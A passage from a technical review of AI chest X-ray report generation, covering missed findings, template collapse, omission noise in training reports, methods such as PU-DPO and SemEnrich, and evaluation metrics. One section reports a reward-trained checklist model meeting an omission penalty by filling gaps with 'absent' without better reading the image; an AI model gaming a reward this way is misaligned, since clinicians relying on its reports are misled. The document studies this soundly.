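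On average, an ASaRG draft listed about one abnormality fewer than the radiologist's report. It listed too few in 45% of cases with a single abnormality and in 69% of cases with several. This difference could arise even if the model handled each abnormality equally well regardless of how many there were. If it omitted each one with a probability of 45%, independently of the rest, it would miss at least one of two in $1-0.55^2$, or 70%, of cases. Either way, the draft is more likely to be incomplete for sicker patients. Some of these omissions were unavoidable because the radiologist had seen the finding on a view that the model did not receive.

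These counts use the radiologist's report as the reference standard. CT is a firmer standard, and researchers at Kobe University used it in *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* to test six models on 247 chest X-rays from a Japanese collection. Of these X-rays, 154 showed one nodule and 93 showed none. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. Five models received a general request for a "concise report", and the sixth received no text. Two radiologists then recorded whether each output mentioned a nodule.

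| Model | Nodule reported when there was one | Nodule reported when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus model | 0.6% | 4.3% |

LLaVA-Rad was the most sensitive model, reporting a nodule in 27.3% of patients who had one, but it reported one about as often in patients who had none. Its sensitivity is therefore no evidence that it can detect nodules, and looks more like the rate at which it writes about them regardless of the image. The researchers describe a trade-off between finding nodules and avoiding false alarms, but only RadVLM and MedGemma mentioned nodules more often when there was one, and both missed about nine in ten or more.

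The test may underestimate what such models can do, because a request for a concise report encourages omissions and the models are small or old compared with those that Gurram and colleagues tested. Radiologists also miss nodules on X-rays, especially subtle ones, and the study had no human readers for comparison. However, larger models have shown the same pattern with pneumothorax, a more urgent finding. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2, all since superseded, on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. The models rarely reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there, but their sensitivity was low for pneumothoraces of every size.

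### Drafts that are nearly all the same

If a program always chooses the most likely next token (greedy decoding), rare findings can disappear completely from its drafts. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) call this result template collapse. They trained the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 60,000 examples from ReXGradient and had it write reports on another 2,000 X-rays, using several methods of choosing the next token.

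With greedy decoding, only 0.3% of the reports were unique, or about six different texts for 2,000 patients. Beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, reached 0.5%. Of the radiologists' reports, 82% were unique. The two methods used between 22 and 38 different terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary.

The team also measured which words lost their usual association with women or men. For each word $w$ they calculated

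$$s(w)=\log\frac{p_F(w)}{p_M(w)}$$

where $p_F$ and $p_M$ are the word's frequencies in women's and men's reports, and divided it by its standard error to get a score $z$. A word counts as erased if $z$ is beyond 2 in either direction in the radiologists' reports but between −1 and 1 in the drafts, and the shift is statistically significant. "Mastectomy", for example, is strongly associated with women, and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator, with men. Greedy decoding made both neutral.

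| How the program chooses words | Unique reports | BERTScore | Erased words | Words with a new association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3% | 0.78 | 32 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.5% | 0.78 | 35 | 3 |
| Random, strongly favouring likely words | 36.3% | 0.76 | 17 | 41 |
| Random, mildly favouring likely words | 97.1% | 0.73 | 4 | 45 |

BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference report, was highest for the near-identical drafts. Most X-rays in such collections are normal, so a standard normal report resembles most reference reports.

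Random choice restored the vocabulary, but didn't necessarily put the words in the right patients' drafts. If a model mentions a rare finding in 2% of its drafts, it has to use the images to pick the right 2%. In the radiologists' reports, "pneumothorax" had no association with either sex ($z=0.15$), but in the drafts from the third row it had a strong association with men ($z=-5.69$), which suggests that the word was appearing in drafts where it didn't belong.

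Word associations with sex measure lost clinical content only indirectly. If radiologists use a word like "nodule" equally often for women and men, it could vanish from every draft without counting as erased. Parikh and colleagues also say that clinicians still need to check whether the erased words matter. The shrunken vocabulary is more direct evidence of omissions, but such a complete collapse isn't typical. With greedy decoding on the same collection, 46% of LLaVA-Rad's reports were unique.

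### What radiologists leave out

Better decoding can't restore a finding that the training reports omit. For instance, radiologists may leave out a mildly enlarged heart when an intensive care doctor ordered the X-ray to check a tube's position. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* measures this omission noise and proposes a correction called PU-DPO.

Two radiologists reviewed X-rays from CheXpert. The team counted a finding as present if either radiologist judged it definitely or probably present, then checked whether the original report mentioned it. Atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

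| Finding | Omission rate: share of present cases that the report doesn't mention | Hidden positive rate: share of unmentioned cases in which the finding is present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Both rates for cardiomegaly are based on the same 14 patients. The radiologists judged the heart enlarged in 32 patients, and the reports on 14 of them did not mention it. In total, 195 reports did not mention cardiomegaly, and most of those patients had hearts of normal size.

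Given the 7.2%, a report that doesn't mention an enlarged heart is a reliable sign of a normal heart for a patient picked at random. But the errors all fall on images that show an enlarged heart, which are the ones a model needs to learn from. If the omissions have nothing to do with how clearly the enlargement shows, a model that puts the probability of an enlarged heart at 100% should give a mention a probability of 0.56. At 85%, the probability of a mention falls to 0.48, and a program that picks the likelier option leaves the finding out.

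The 43.8% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 32 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 61%. Counting a finding when only one radiologist saw it also probably adds some doubtful cases. A second test set in the same paper gives a higher rate despite a stricter rule. A majority of five radiologists found cardiomegaly in 151 of 500 studies, and an automatic labeller found no mention of it in the reports on 102 of those (68%).

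### Training on pairs that differ in one finding

PU-DPO is a "positive-unlabeled" form of DPO, the preference training that Banerjee and colleagues used against stale comparisons. It treats an image as positive for a finding if the report mentions that finding, and as unlabeled instead of negative if the report doesn't.

Each training pair starts from a draft by the model itself. The program picks one of seven disease subtypes, such as a small left effusion or mild cardiomegaly, and a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, edits the draft to agree with the radiologist's report about that disease. It then makes a second version by adding or removing the finding, with instructions to change nothing else. If the radiologist mentioned the finding, the version with it is preferred. If not, ordinary DPO would prefer the version without it, which introduces omission noise.

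A radiologist checked 70 of the pairs and considered 67 of the 69 rated pairs usable. The weakest were those whose report mentioned the finding, with the preferred text clinically correct in only 14 of 20. The editing mostly preserved the certainty of the original report, whose author may have had more views of the chest.

The editing instructions also require deleting statements that the finding is absent. If the radiologist wrote "no pleural effusion", the preferred text doesn't mention effusions, so the method may encourage missing negatives while it reduces omitted abnormalities.

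### The corrected loss

Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training prefers the text with the finding, as DPO calculates it. For an image with the finding, the loss is $-\log p$. For one without it, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. If the true labels were known, training would minimise

$$R=\alpha R_p^{+}+(1-\alpha)R_n^{-}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of images that show the finding, $R_p^{+}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over those images, and $R_n^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-p)$ over the rest. Nobody knows which images belong to the rest, so the program can't calculate $R_n^{-}$ directly. It can calculate the average of $-\log(1-p)$ over all images, $R_X^{-}$, which is a mixture:

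$$R_X^{-}=\alpha R_p^{-}+(1-\alpha)R_n^{-}$$

Here $R_p^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-p)$ over the images that show the finding. Solving for $(1-\alpha)R_n^{-}$ and substituting it into the first formula gives the loss that PU-DPO uses:

$$R=\alpha R_p^{+}-\alpha R_p^{-}+R_X^{-}$$

The last term trains the model to leave the finding out of the report for every image. The middle term subtracts the part of this that comes from images with the finding, and the first term trains the model to mention the finding for those images. The program estimates $R_p^{+}$ and $R_p^{-}$ from images whose reports mention the finding, and uses these images to represent those whose reports should have mentioned it but didn't.

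In an invented example, 40 of 100 images show the finding, but only 30 of those 40 images have reports that mention it. The model gives $p=0.9$ to all 40 and $p=0.2$ to the other 60. Each image pushes the model towards mentioning the finding with strength $1-p$ if its report mentions it, or towards omitting it with strength $p$ if not. The table adds up these pushes.

| Method | 30 mentioned cases | 10 unmentioned cases | 60 images without the finding |
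|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the true labels | 3 towards mentioning | 1 towards mentioning | 12 towards silence |
| Ordinary DPO | 3 towards mentioning | 9 towards silence | 12 towards silence |
| PU-DPO | 13 towards mentioning | 9 towards silence | 12 towards silence |

In ordinary DPO, the ten unmentioned cases outweigh the 30 mentioned ones. PU-DPO can't identify the unmentioned cases, so they push just as hard towards leaving the finding out, but it makes the mentioned cases push harder. The net push from images with the finding is then 13 − 9 = 4 towards mentioning it, the same as with the true labels.

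To estimate $\alpha$, which the method needs, the team trained a classifier to separate images whose reports mention the finding from the rest, and looked at the highest scores. If no truly negative image scores above some threshold, the unlabelled images above it must be hidden cases, which show the finding although their reports don't mention it. The team could then use the number of these images to estimate the total number of hidden cases. For mild cardiomegaly, the estimated share of unlabelled images that were hidden cases was 8.9% in CheXpert and 15.5% in MIMIC-CXR.

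### More findings, and more false positives

To test the correction under controlled conditions, the team took CheXpert cases with confirmed labels and deleted a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive mentions before training MedGemma. Deleting 30% lowered sensitivity for cardiomegaly from 0.77 to 0.68 with ordinary DPO, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 with PU-DPO. The correction therefore protected sensitivity well, but the conditions were ideal because the team supplied the exact value of $\alpha$ and made the omissions random.

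The team then trained three models on the real reports and tested them on patients whose reports explicitly stated whether a finding was present or absent. The table combines the results for pleural effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly. A false positive here is a finding in the draft that the radiologist had ruled out in the report.

| Model and collection | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after PU-DPO | False positives before | False positives after PU-DPO |
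|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, CheXpert | 72.6% | 79.3% | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 67.8% | 82.5% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| MedGemma, CheXpert | 81.6% | 84.9% | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 83.3% | 87.4% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| NV-Reason, CheXpert | 84.9% | 84.7% | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| NV-Reason, MIMIC-CXR | 86.7% | 88.9% | 19.8% | 18.0% |

Sensitivity rose in five of the six tests, and false positives rose in four. The team calls the loss of specificity modest, but for LLaVA-Rad on CheXpert false positives increased by two thirds. At these rates, drafts for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had a particular finding, would include about 13 more true cases and 58 more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how reliably a radiologist would remove the false ones. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs had already raised the false-positive rate from 11.0% to 15.3%, so the correction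 caused only part of the increase.

Ordinary next-word training on the reports lowered sensitivity for these three findings in all six tests. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity fell from 83.3% to 62.8%, although the drafts' wording became closer to the radiologists'. Omission noise would produce such a drop, but the training also changed the style and length of the drafts, which may account for part of it.

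A more direct test is whether the drafts include findings that the original reports omitted. On the 500 studies labelled by five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more of these findings than ordinary DPO did, but the team cautions that the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement. The correction did not help with cardiomegaly, the finding omitted most often.

Lowering $\alpha$ also reduces invented findings but increases omissions. In the controlled test for effusion with 20% of mentions deleted, the true value of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.95. Setting it to 0.6 gave 0.81 and 0.93, and setting it to 0.4 gave 0.69 and 0.96, about the same as ordinary DPO. The paper's main text calls a low estimate the safe choice, but its appendix recommends erring slightly high.

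### Are the omissions random?

PU-DPO assumes that radiologists are equally likely to mention every case within a subtype. This is in tension with the paper's premise that reports omit subtle findings. Dividing diseases into subtypes helps if the omissions depend only on size, severity or side. But "mild cardiomegaly" covers everything from hearts just over the limit to plainly enlarged ones, and radiologists probably mention the plainly enlarged ones more often. The reason for the scan matters too, since a radiologist may mention a mildly enlarged heart in a patient with breathlessness but leave out an identical one when checking a tube.

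PU-DPO goes wrong in the 100-image example if the ten unmentioned cases are subtler than the rest. Suppose the model gives them $p=0.6$ instead of 0.9. Training with the true labels would then push the model towards mentioning them with a total strength of 4. PU-DPO instead pushes it towards silence on them with a strength of 6, while still pushing it towards mentioning the obvious cases with a strength of 13. The net push is correct (13 − 6 = 3 + 4), but the model learns to report obvious cases more confidently and to stay silent on subtle ones. The estimate of $\alpha$ is also less accurate, because subtle hidden cases seldom reach the classifier's highest scores and so tend to go uncounted.

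The team tested the assumption by comparing how MedGemma's image encoder represents mentioned and unmentioned cases. The two groups differed significantly for cardiomegaly ($p=0.016$), which is consistent with the correction failing for that disease. They did not differ significantly for atelectasis ($p=0.98$) or effusion ($p=0.94$). This is weak support for the assumption, particularly for effusion, which had only 20 unmentioned cases. The encoder may also miss subtle differences that matter, and the test compared whole diseases, not the individual subtypes the assumption concerns.

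The radiologists in the first study rated each finding they saw as mild, moderate or severe. Comparing omission rates between those grades would show directly whether reports omit milder cases more often. Comparing patients with the same grade but different reasons for the scan would test whether the reason affects omissions, which the subtypes can't show.

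## Normal findings left unsaid

Leaving out a normal finding is often the right choice, so a missing negative is harder to judge than a missed abnormality. Developers have tried to make drafts more complete by adding negatives to the training reports, giving each organ its own heading, and penalising models for skipping findings. These methods all make a model more likely to write negatives, but some of the added negatives will be false unless the model also gets better at reading the image.

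### What silence can mean

Suppose a doctor has just placed a central line and orders an X-ray. The needle can puncture the lung, so the doctor needs to know whether there is a pneumothorax as well as where the tube ends. The AI draft gives the tube's position and describes the heart as normal, but doesn't mention a pneumothorax. The model may have detected none, overlooked one, or reproduced a common type of report that doesn't mention pneumothorax, whatever the image shows. Without an explicit "no pneumothorax", the doctor can't tell which of these happened and has to open the image or ask a radiologist.

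*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention that radiologists document an absence by stating it, so a report that doesn't mention a finding establishes neither its presence nor its absence. The paper cites guidance on structured reporting, including a paper by the European Society of Radiology, in which templates prompt the radiologist for relevant negatives. Which negatives are relevant depends mainly on the reason for the scan. For example, "no pneumothorax" is relevant for almost any patient after a needle has been near the lung.

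A negative finding can also show where an abnormality stops. Kang and colleagues reproduce the report on the patient who had fluid drained from the chest. The radiologist describes fluid and air on the right and adds "No left pleural effusion or pneumothorax". Without that line, the doctor would not know whether the left side was normal.

Even an explicit negative covers less than a quick reader may assume. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for scoring reports finding by finding, has rules for what each kind of negative excludes:

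| Sentence | Still possible |
|---|---|
| No consolidation | A mass or nodule |
| No nodular lesion in the lungs | Bullae (air-filled spaces in the lung) |
| No bowel obstruction or dilatation | Inflammation of the colon |
| No cause for the pain | Any finding, since the sentence names none |

By the same rules, calling an organ "normal" or "unremarkable" does exclude its abnormalities, so a short report can rule out many findings. But "the lungs are clear" doesn't obviously exclude a pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung.

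### The case for short reports

The Royal College of Radiologists advises against irrelevant negatives, and a nodule is easier to overlook among a dozen normal findings. Radiologists also have practical objections to templates that require an entry for everything. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which structured reporting made reports clearer and more complete, but add that many radiologists find it rigid and slower than free text. A list of separate organs also suits chest X-rays poorly, because the reader has to assess several structures together.

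AI drafts add another reason for brevity. When a radiologist writes "no pneumothorax", that is evidence that someone looked for one. It is much weaker evidence when a model writes it, because a model can produce the same sentence for every patient, as in the near-identical drafts from greedy decoding. Each extra negative is also one more statement for the signing radiologist to check.

These are good arguments against long, standard lists of negatives, but a report should still include the negative that the doctor needs. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design for reporting software, takes a middle position by recommending that the template set out which findings to record for each type of examination, because no single template suits them all. For chest X-rays, the reason for the examination probably matters as much as the type, since the same frontal view can be used to check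 a tube or look for pneumonia.

### Why models leave negatives out

Training reports encourage negatives only weakly. In CheXpert Plus, among images whose reports neither describe nor suspect a pneumothorax, only 28% come with a statement that there is none. A model that can't tell which of these patients needs the statement will therefore usually leave it out. (The true figure for findings sections is probably higher, because most of these reports don't have one.)

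The reason for the scan would help the model tell these patients apart, but models that receive only an image don't have it. They may learn to mention pneumothorax more often when the image shows a new line, but the image won't show that the doctor has just taken a needle out.

Some developers label unmentioned findings as absent before training starts. The labelling program CheXbert marks each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention it. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) follow an earlier convention and convert every blank to negative when they train their image encoder. This is convenient because each disease then has a yes or no label, but it also trains the encoder to treat an effusion as absent when the radiologist simply left it out of the report.

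### Putting the negatives back: SemEnrich

Gulluk and Gevaert try to restore the negatives that radiologists omit. Their method, SemEnrich, needs no new labels from radiologists, because it takes the missing sentences from other patients' reports. They applied it to the findings sections of ReXGradient-160K in four steps:

1. A small language model converts each of 184,535 different sentences into a list of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then forms 3,216 groups, such as one containing "no pneumothorax is seen" and "there is no pneumothorax". The other 118,058 sentences fit no group. They stay in their own reports, but the program never adds them to others.
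2. The language model DeepSeek-R1 reads one random sentence from each cluster and labels the whole cluster normal or abnormal.
3. The program links two clusters if sentences from both appear together in at least three training reports, and if that pairing makes up more than 0.1% of all the pairings for one of the clusters.
4. It adds normal clusters to a report until no more fit. Each new cluster must have a link to every cluster already in the report and to every other addition. Several sets of additions may qualify, so the program picks one at random each time the report comes up in training, and appends one sentence from each cluster in the set.

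In one example, a report describes a suspected mass near the right hilum and airspace disease in the right upper lobe. The program adds that the bones of the chest are intact and the lung volumes are normal. In another version, it adds that the trachea (windpipe) is midline. A large mass can push the windpipe to one side, so only the image can show whether that addition is true.

The linking rule is meant to prevent contradictions, but sentences that appear together in real reports can still conflict. The example report contains both "Lungs are clear" and "Airspace disease is present". If three radiologists have written this combination, the rule lets the program add "lungs are clear" to other reports of airspace disease.

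Gulluk and Gevaert also ran SemEnrich on 20,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR. It added sentences to 58.8% of them, with an average of 1.2 additions each. These were the commonest:

| Restored finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Normal heart size | 22.0% |
| Normal bones | 21.8% |
| Neither effusion nor pneumothorax | 19.6% |
| No pneumothorax (on its own) | 11.0% |
| Normal blood vessels in the lungs | 8.2% |

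The list is reassuring in that it contains the normal findings a chest radiologist would expect to see. However, the five shares add up to 83 additions per 100 reports, while an average of 1.2 additions in 58.8% of reports gives only 71. The table may count every set that qualified for a report, including those the program didn't draw.

### What the enriched reports changed

Gulluk and Gevaert tested the effect by training models, using five different language models, on three versions of the reports: the originals, the enriched ones, and a version with the same number of extra sentences drawn at random from other clusters. They left the test reports as the radiologists wrote them. The table gives averages over the five language models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

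| Score | Original reports | Enriched reports | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 67.29 | 69.54 | 66.91 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 25.72 | 27.64 | 22.90 |
| CheXbert-F1, 14 labels | 36.03 | 36.90 | 28.16 |
| CheXbert-F1, 5 labels | 20.95 | 22.06 | 20.63 |

The abstract reports gains of 7.47% for RadGraph-F1 and 5.30% for CheXbert-F1, which measures agreement on disease labels. Both gains are relative, and the CheXbert-F1 figure is for the five-label version. With all 14 labels, the relative gain is 2.4%, or 0.87 points, which is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. One of the five language models scored lower on both versions of CheXbert-F1 with enriched reports. Gains were larger on MIMIC-CXR, at 2.59 points for RadGraph-F1 and 3.10 for CheXbert-F1, but that test used only one language model.

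Random additions lowered every average, so longer reports alone don't explain the gains. But the random sentences could be normal or abnormal, so many of them added false diseases to the training reports. A fairer comparison would add random normal sentences and ignore the links between clusters, or add the same five common negatives to every report that lacks them. If either worked equally well, the clusters and links would be unnecessary.

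The scores also depend on how much the radiologist wrote. Gulluk and Gevaert note that an extra negative raises a draft's score when the reference report contains it and lowers the score when the report is terse. In a separate experiment, they used the clusters as a reward, giving a draft credit for covering the same clusters as the radiologist's findings. This improved the wording of the impressions, but the reward penalises true negatives that the radiologist left out, which the enrichment is supposed to restore.

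### Are the restored negatives true?

SemEnrich does not use the image when it adds a negative, and Gulluk and Gevaert acknowledge that no radiologist verified the additions. They did check whether the normal clusters contained any abnormal sentences, and found that 99.78% of the sentences were normal, weighted by how often the program uses each cluster. That kind of error is therefore rare, but a normal sentence can still be false for a particular patient. The more serious risk is that the program adds "no pleural effusion" to the report of a patient whose effusion the radiologist didn't mention.

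In the radiologist study in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, 16 of 81 CheXpert cases whose reports did not mention an effusion had one. If a program added "no pleural effusion" to all 81 reports, about one in five of the additions would be false. With so few cases, the true rate in similar patients could be from about 13% to 30%.

That rate doesn't apply directly to SemEnrich, because CheXpert comes from Stanford and SemEnrich used reports from other hospitals. The radiologist study may also have counted some effusions that weren't there, and SemEnrich adds the sentence to only some of the reports that lack it.

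How common effusions are makes an even bigger difference. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients with an effusion, $o$ the share of those patients whose reports don't mention it, and $s$ the share of patients without one whose reports don't mention effusions either. The share of silent reports that hide an effusion is then

$$\frac{\pi o}{\pi o+(1-\pi)s}$$

The radiologist study puts $o$ at 11.3%. If $s$ is 50% (an invented figure) and 60% of patients have an effusion, 25% of the reports that don't mention an effusion are for patients who have one. If only 20% of patients have an effusion, that share falls to 5%. Effusions were very common in the radiologist study (142 cases, compared with 32 enlarged hearts), so the study's rate is probably too high for a more ordinary group of patients.

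If the program adds "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" to 19.6% of 20,000 reports, even a 5% error rate would put about 200 false statements in the training data. At the rate from the radiologist study, there would be nearly 800.

False additions would also do more harm than the omissions they replace. In the same study, reports left out 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts, so adding "normal heart size" to every report that doesn't mention heart size would label almost half of the enlarged hearts as normal. A model trained on those reports would learn to call these hearts normal instead of just leaving them out, and a doctor who reads that a heart is normal has less reason to look again.

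A radiologist could measure the problem by comparing a few hundred of the added sentences with the images. Developers could also run an existing disease classifier on each image and block any negative that it contradicts. This check would catch obvious errors, but probably not the subtle effusions that radiologists also tend to leave out.

### A heading for every organ

Structured reports make omissions easier to see. Delbrouck and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus under eight fixed headings: lungs and airways, pleura, cardiovascular, hila and mediastinum, tubes and devices, bones and chest wall, abdomen, and other. Each section should list "all relevant positive and negative findings". A reader can look under "Pleura" to check whether the report mentions a pneumothorax.

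However, the format does not fill the gaps. The instructions forbid GPT-4 from extrapolating, which is sensible because it has only the text. If the radiologist did not mention the pleura, the structured report has no pleura section, and a model trained on it learns the same omission. Delbrouck and colleagues also give a score of zero to any section in a draft that the reference report lacks, so a model gains nothing by correctly adding "Pleura: no pneumothorax" to such a report.

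On the main test set, drafts from four models trained on these reports included between 70% and 86% of the sections in the reference reports. Between 23% and 31% of the sections in the drafts had no counterpart in the references. Some of those extra sections may have contained true and useful negatives, but the scores don't distinguish these from mistakes.

Other designs force the model to give an answer. *S-RRG-Bench* (2025) describes one system that fills in a form by asking the model a series of questions about the image, and another that starts with a template and replaces parts of it. Both replace ambiguous omissions with definite claims. If the template's default text describes normal findings, then whenever the model overlooks an abnormality, the report explicitly states that the patient doesn't have it.

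### Does "not mentioned" mean "absent"?

Vosoughi and colleagues tested this with two models. The first, a checklist model, marks each of 12 findings on a frontal X-ray as present or absent. It is instructed to mark all 12 but can skip some. The second, the checker, receives the resulting checklist and one sentence from a radiologist's report, such as "No pleural effusion". It judges whether the sentence is true using only the checklist, not the image.

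Each sentence comes with two X-rays from CheXpert Plus. Their labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the one the sentence mentions, so the sentence is correct for one image and wrong for the other. The labels were extracted automatically from the reports, not assigned by radiologists who looked at the images.

The team gave the checkers the same checklists in two forms. One left out the skipped findings, and the other listed them all as absent. The table shows how often five of the eight checkers accepted a negative sentence about a skipped finding.

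| Checker | Correct sentences, gaps left | Wrong sentences, gaps left | Correct sentences, gaps filled | Wrong sentences, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.0% | 54.4% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.0% | 65.8% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79.0% | 71.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.0% | 83.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

When a report didn't mention a finding, Phi-4-mini almost always treated it as absent, while Gemma-3-4B almost never did. Stating the missing normal findings made the checkers much more consistent, but they then accepted nearly all sentences, wrong or correct.

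Neither interpretation works, because an omission from these models' checklists is almost no evidence of whether the finding is present or absent. On X-rays from patients the team had kept out of training, the checklists skipped the finding in question 189 times out of 1,096 when it was labelled absent and 184 times out of 1,096 when it was labelled present. The radiologists' omissions in the effusion study were more informative, since most of the reports that didn't mention an effusion were for patients without one.

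After the team added a sentence telling each checker that any finding missing from the checklist was absent, Qwen3-VL-8B relied less on written absences, but MedGemma showed no detectable change. In one case, the checklist listed an enlarged outline of the heart and mediastinum and ended with "No other abnormalities are visible in this radiograph." Both checkers still rejected "No pleural effusions" on the grounds that the checklist didn't mention effusions.

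### Penalising omission

The team also trained the checklist model with rewards. The model earned 1 point if its checklist led the checker, Qwen3-VL-8B, to the right verdict and 0 if not. The program entered every skipped finding as absent before the checker read the checklist, so the model lost no points for skipping a finding. After three training runs that differed only in random seed, the model listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings, compared with 10.4 before training. In the run with the shortest lists, 30% of the checklists had only one finding.

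Vosoughi and colleagues then repeated the three runs with a penalty equal to a quarter of the share of findings skipped, so a checklist missing three of the 12 would lose 0.0625 points. All three models now listed all 12 findings for every X-ray in the validation set.

But the complete checklists were no better at distinguishing the paired images. The team measured this as the share of correct sentences a checker accepts minus the share of wrong sentences it accepts, so a checker that ignores the image scores zero. Compared with runs without a penalty, the score changed by −1.4 percentage points with a simple rule as the checker, −2.0 with MedGemma and +0.7 with Qwen3-VL-8B. All three changes could be due to chance, and the data rule out gains of more than about 4 points.

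The reward's design probably explains this. The program already treated skipped findings as absent, so a model that writes "absent" in every gap gets the same verdict as before and avoids the penalty without examining the image any more closely. The penalty depends only on whether an entry exists, and the model loses points for a wrong entry only if the one sentence being tested concerns that finding.

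One of the three runs with the penalty was less accurate than its matching run without it. On 149 images for which a negative sentence was correct, it marked the finding that sentence ruled out as present on 69 (46.3%), compared with 42 (28.2%) for the matching run. The other two runs marked fewer findings as present than their matching runs, so the penalty did not have a consistent effect. Still, the first result shows that a model can fill a gap with an invented abnormality as well as with a false negative.

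All of these models were poor at interpreting X-rays. Even the runs without a penalty scored only about 16 out of 100 with the simple rule on patients held out of training. A penalty might work better on a model that can detect the findings but has learned to omit them.

Training on complete examples can fail too. In another experiment, the team trained the checklist model to copy full 12-item checklists made from the labels. On average only 1.63 of the 12 findings were present, so a checklist that marks every finding absent is 86% correct, and the model learned to produce that checklist for 432 of 476 X-rays. Giving the rarer "present" entries about six times as much weight fixed the problem. This version distinguished the paired images better than the reward-trained model did, although the team ran it only once.

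Vosoughi and colleagues suggest rewarding correct statements of presence and absence separately. That would remove the incentive to fill gaps with guesses, but it requires reliable labels for absence, and a report that doesn't mention a finding can't supply them.

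## How the errors are counted and what the counts miss

Most error rates in this field come from programs that search the draft for certain words or compare it with the radiologist's report. Few come from a person comparing the draft with the X-ray. The programs work only with text, so their results depend on what the radiologist chose to write as well as on what the model got wrong.

### Counting comparison words

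The simplest way to count comparisons is to search for a list of words, such as the 43 fragments that Banerjee and colleagues used to measure the effect of preference training. The list's count matched the human readers' count in 135 of 165 drafts (82%) and was usually too high in the rest. However, the readers found no comparisons in 119 of the drafts, so a program that always returned zero would have matched them 72% of the time. The list is accurate enough to show a large drop between two versions of a model, but not to estimate how often a good model makes the error.

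Li and colleagues, who tested activation steering, measured the history-comparison span rate (HSR), the share of a draft's tokens that belong to comparison phrases. Their list of these phrases includes "chronic" and "persistent", so "chronic rib fracture" raises the rate, although a radiologist can often recognise an old fracture from a single image. The rate also depends on length. If each word is one token, "Heart size is unchanged. No pneumothorax." has an HSR of 1/6, or 17%. Adding "No pleural effusion. Bones are intact." halves the rate to 8% without removing the stale comparison. Conversely, a model that omits real findings can have a higher HSR without making more comparisons.

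Both counts include comparisons whether or not they are justified. That doesn't matter when the model had no earlier scan, because every comparison is then unfounded. When the model does have an earlier scan, a correct "unchanged" and a wrong one count the same, so developers need a score for statements of change, such as LCC or Rad-Δ.

### Agreement with the radiologist's report

CheXbert-F1 compares the disease labels in a draft with those in the reference report. In its usual form, it gives credit for diseases that both report as present and treats "absent" and "not mentioned" alike. A draft can therefore leave out "no pneumothorax", or add it, without changing the score. Many papers also use a version with only five labels, which Jeong and colleagues list as atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. On that version, even missing an actual pneumothorax doesn't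 lower a draft's score.

RadGraph-F1 compares clinical entities and the relations between them, including entities that the text describes as absent. Suppose the radiologist wrote "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the draft has only "No pneumothorax." If we count only entities, the draft has one of the radiologist's three ("pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax"), so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. The F1 is also 0.5 if the texts are swapped and the draft adds a true negative that the radiologist left out, so the score penalises a missing negative and an extra one equally.

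RadCliQ is a weighted sum of several such scores, with weights chosen to predict how many errors radiologists would count in a draft, so a lower value is better. It is the default score on the public ranking ReXrank. Because its component scores compare wording, RadCliQ is sensitive to wording too.

### The six error types of ReXVal

The radiologists' counts behind RadCliQ come from ReXVal, which most later scores also use as a test. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, took 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR and paired each with four candidate reports. Six radiologists compared the texts and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors of six types:

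1. a false finding
2. an omitted finding
3. a finding in the wrong place
4. a finding with the wrong severity
5. a comparison that the reference does not contain
6. an omitted comparison that describes a change from an earlier study

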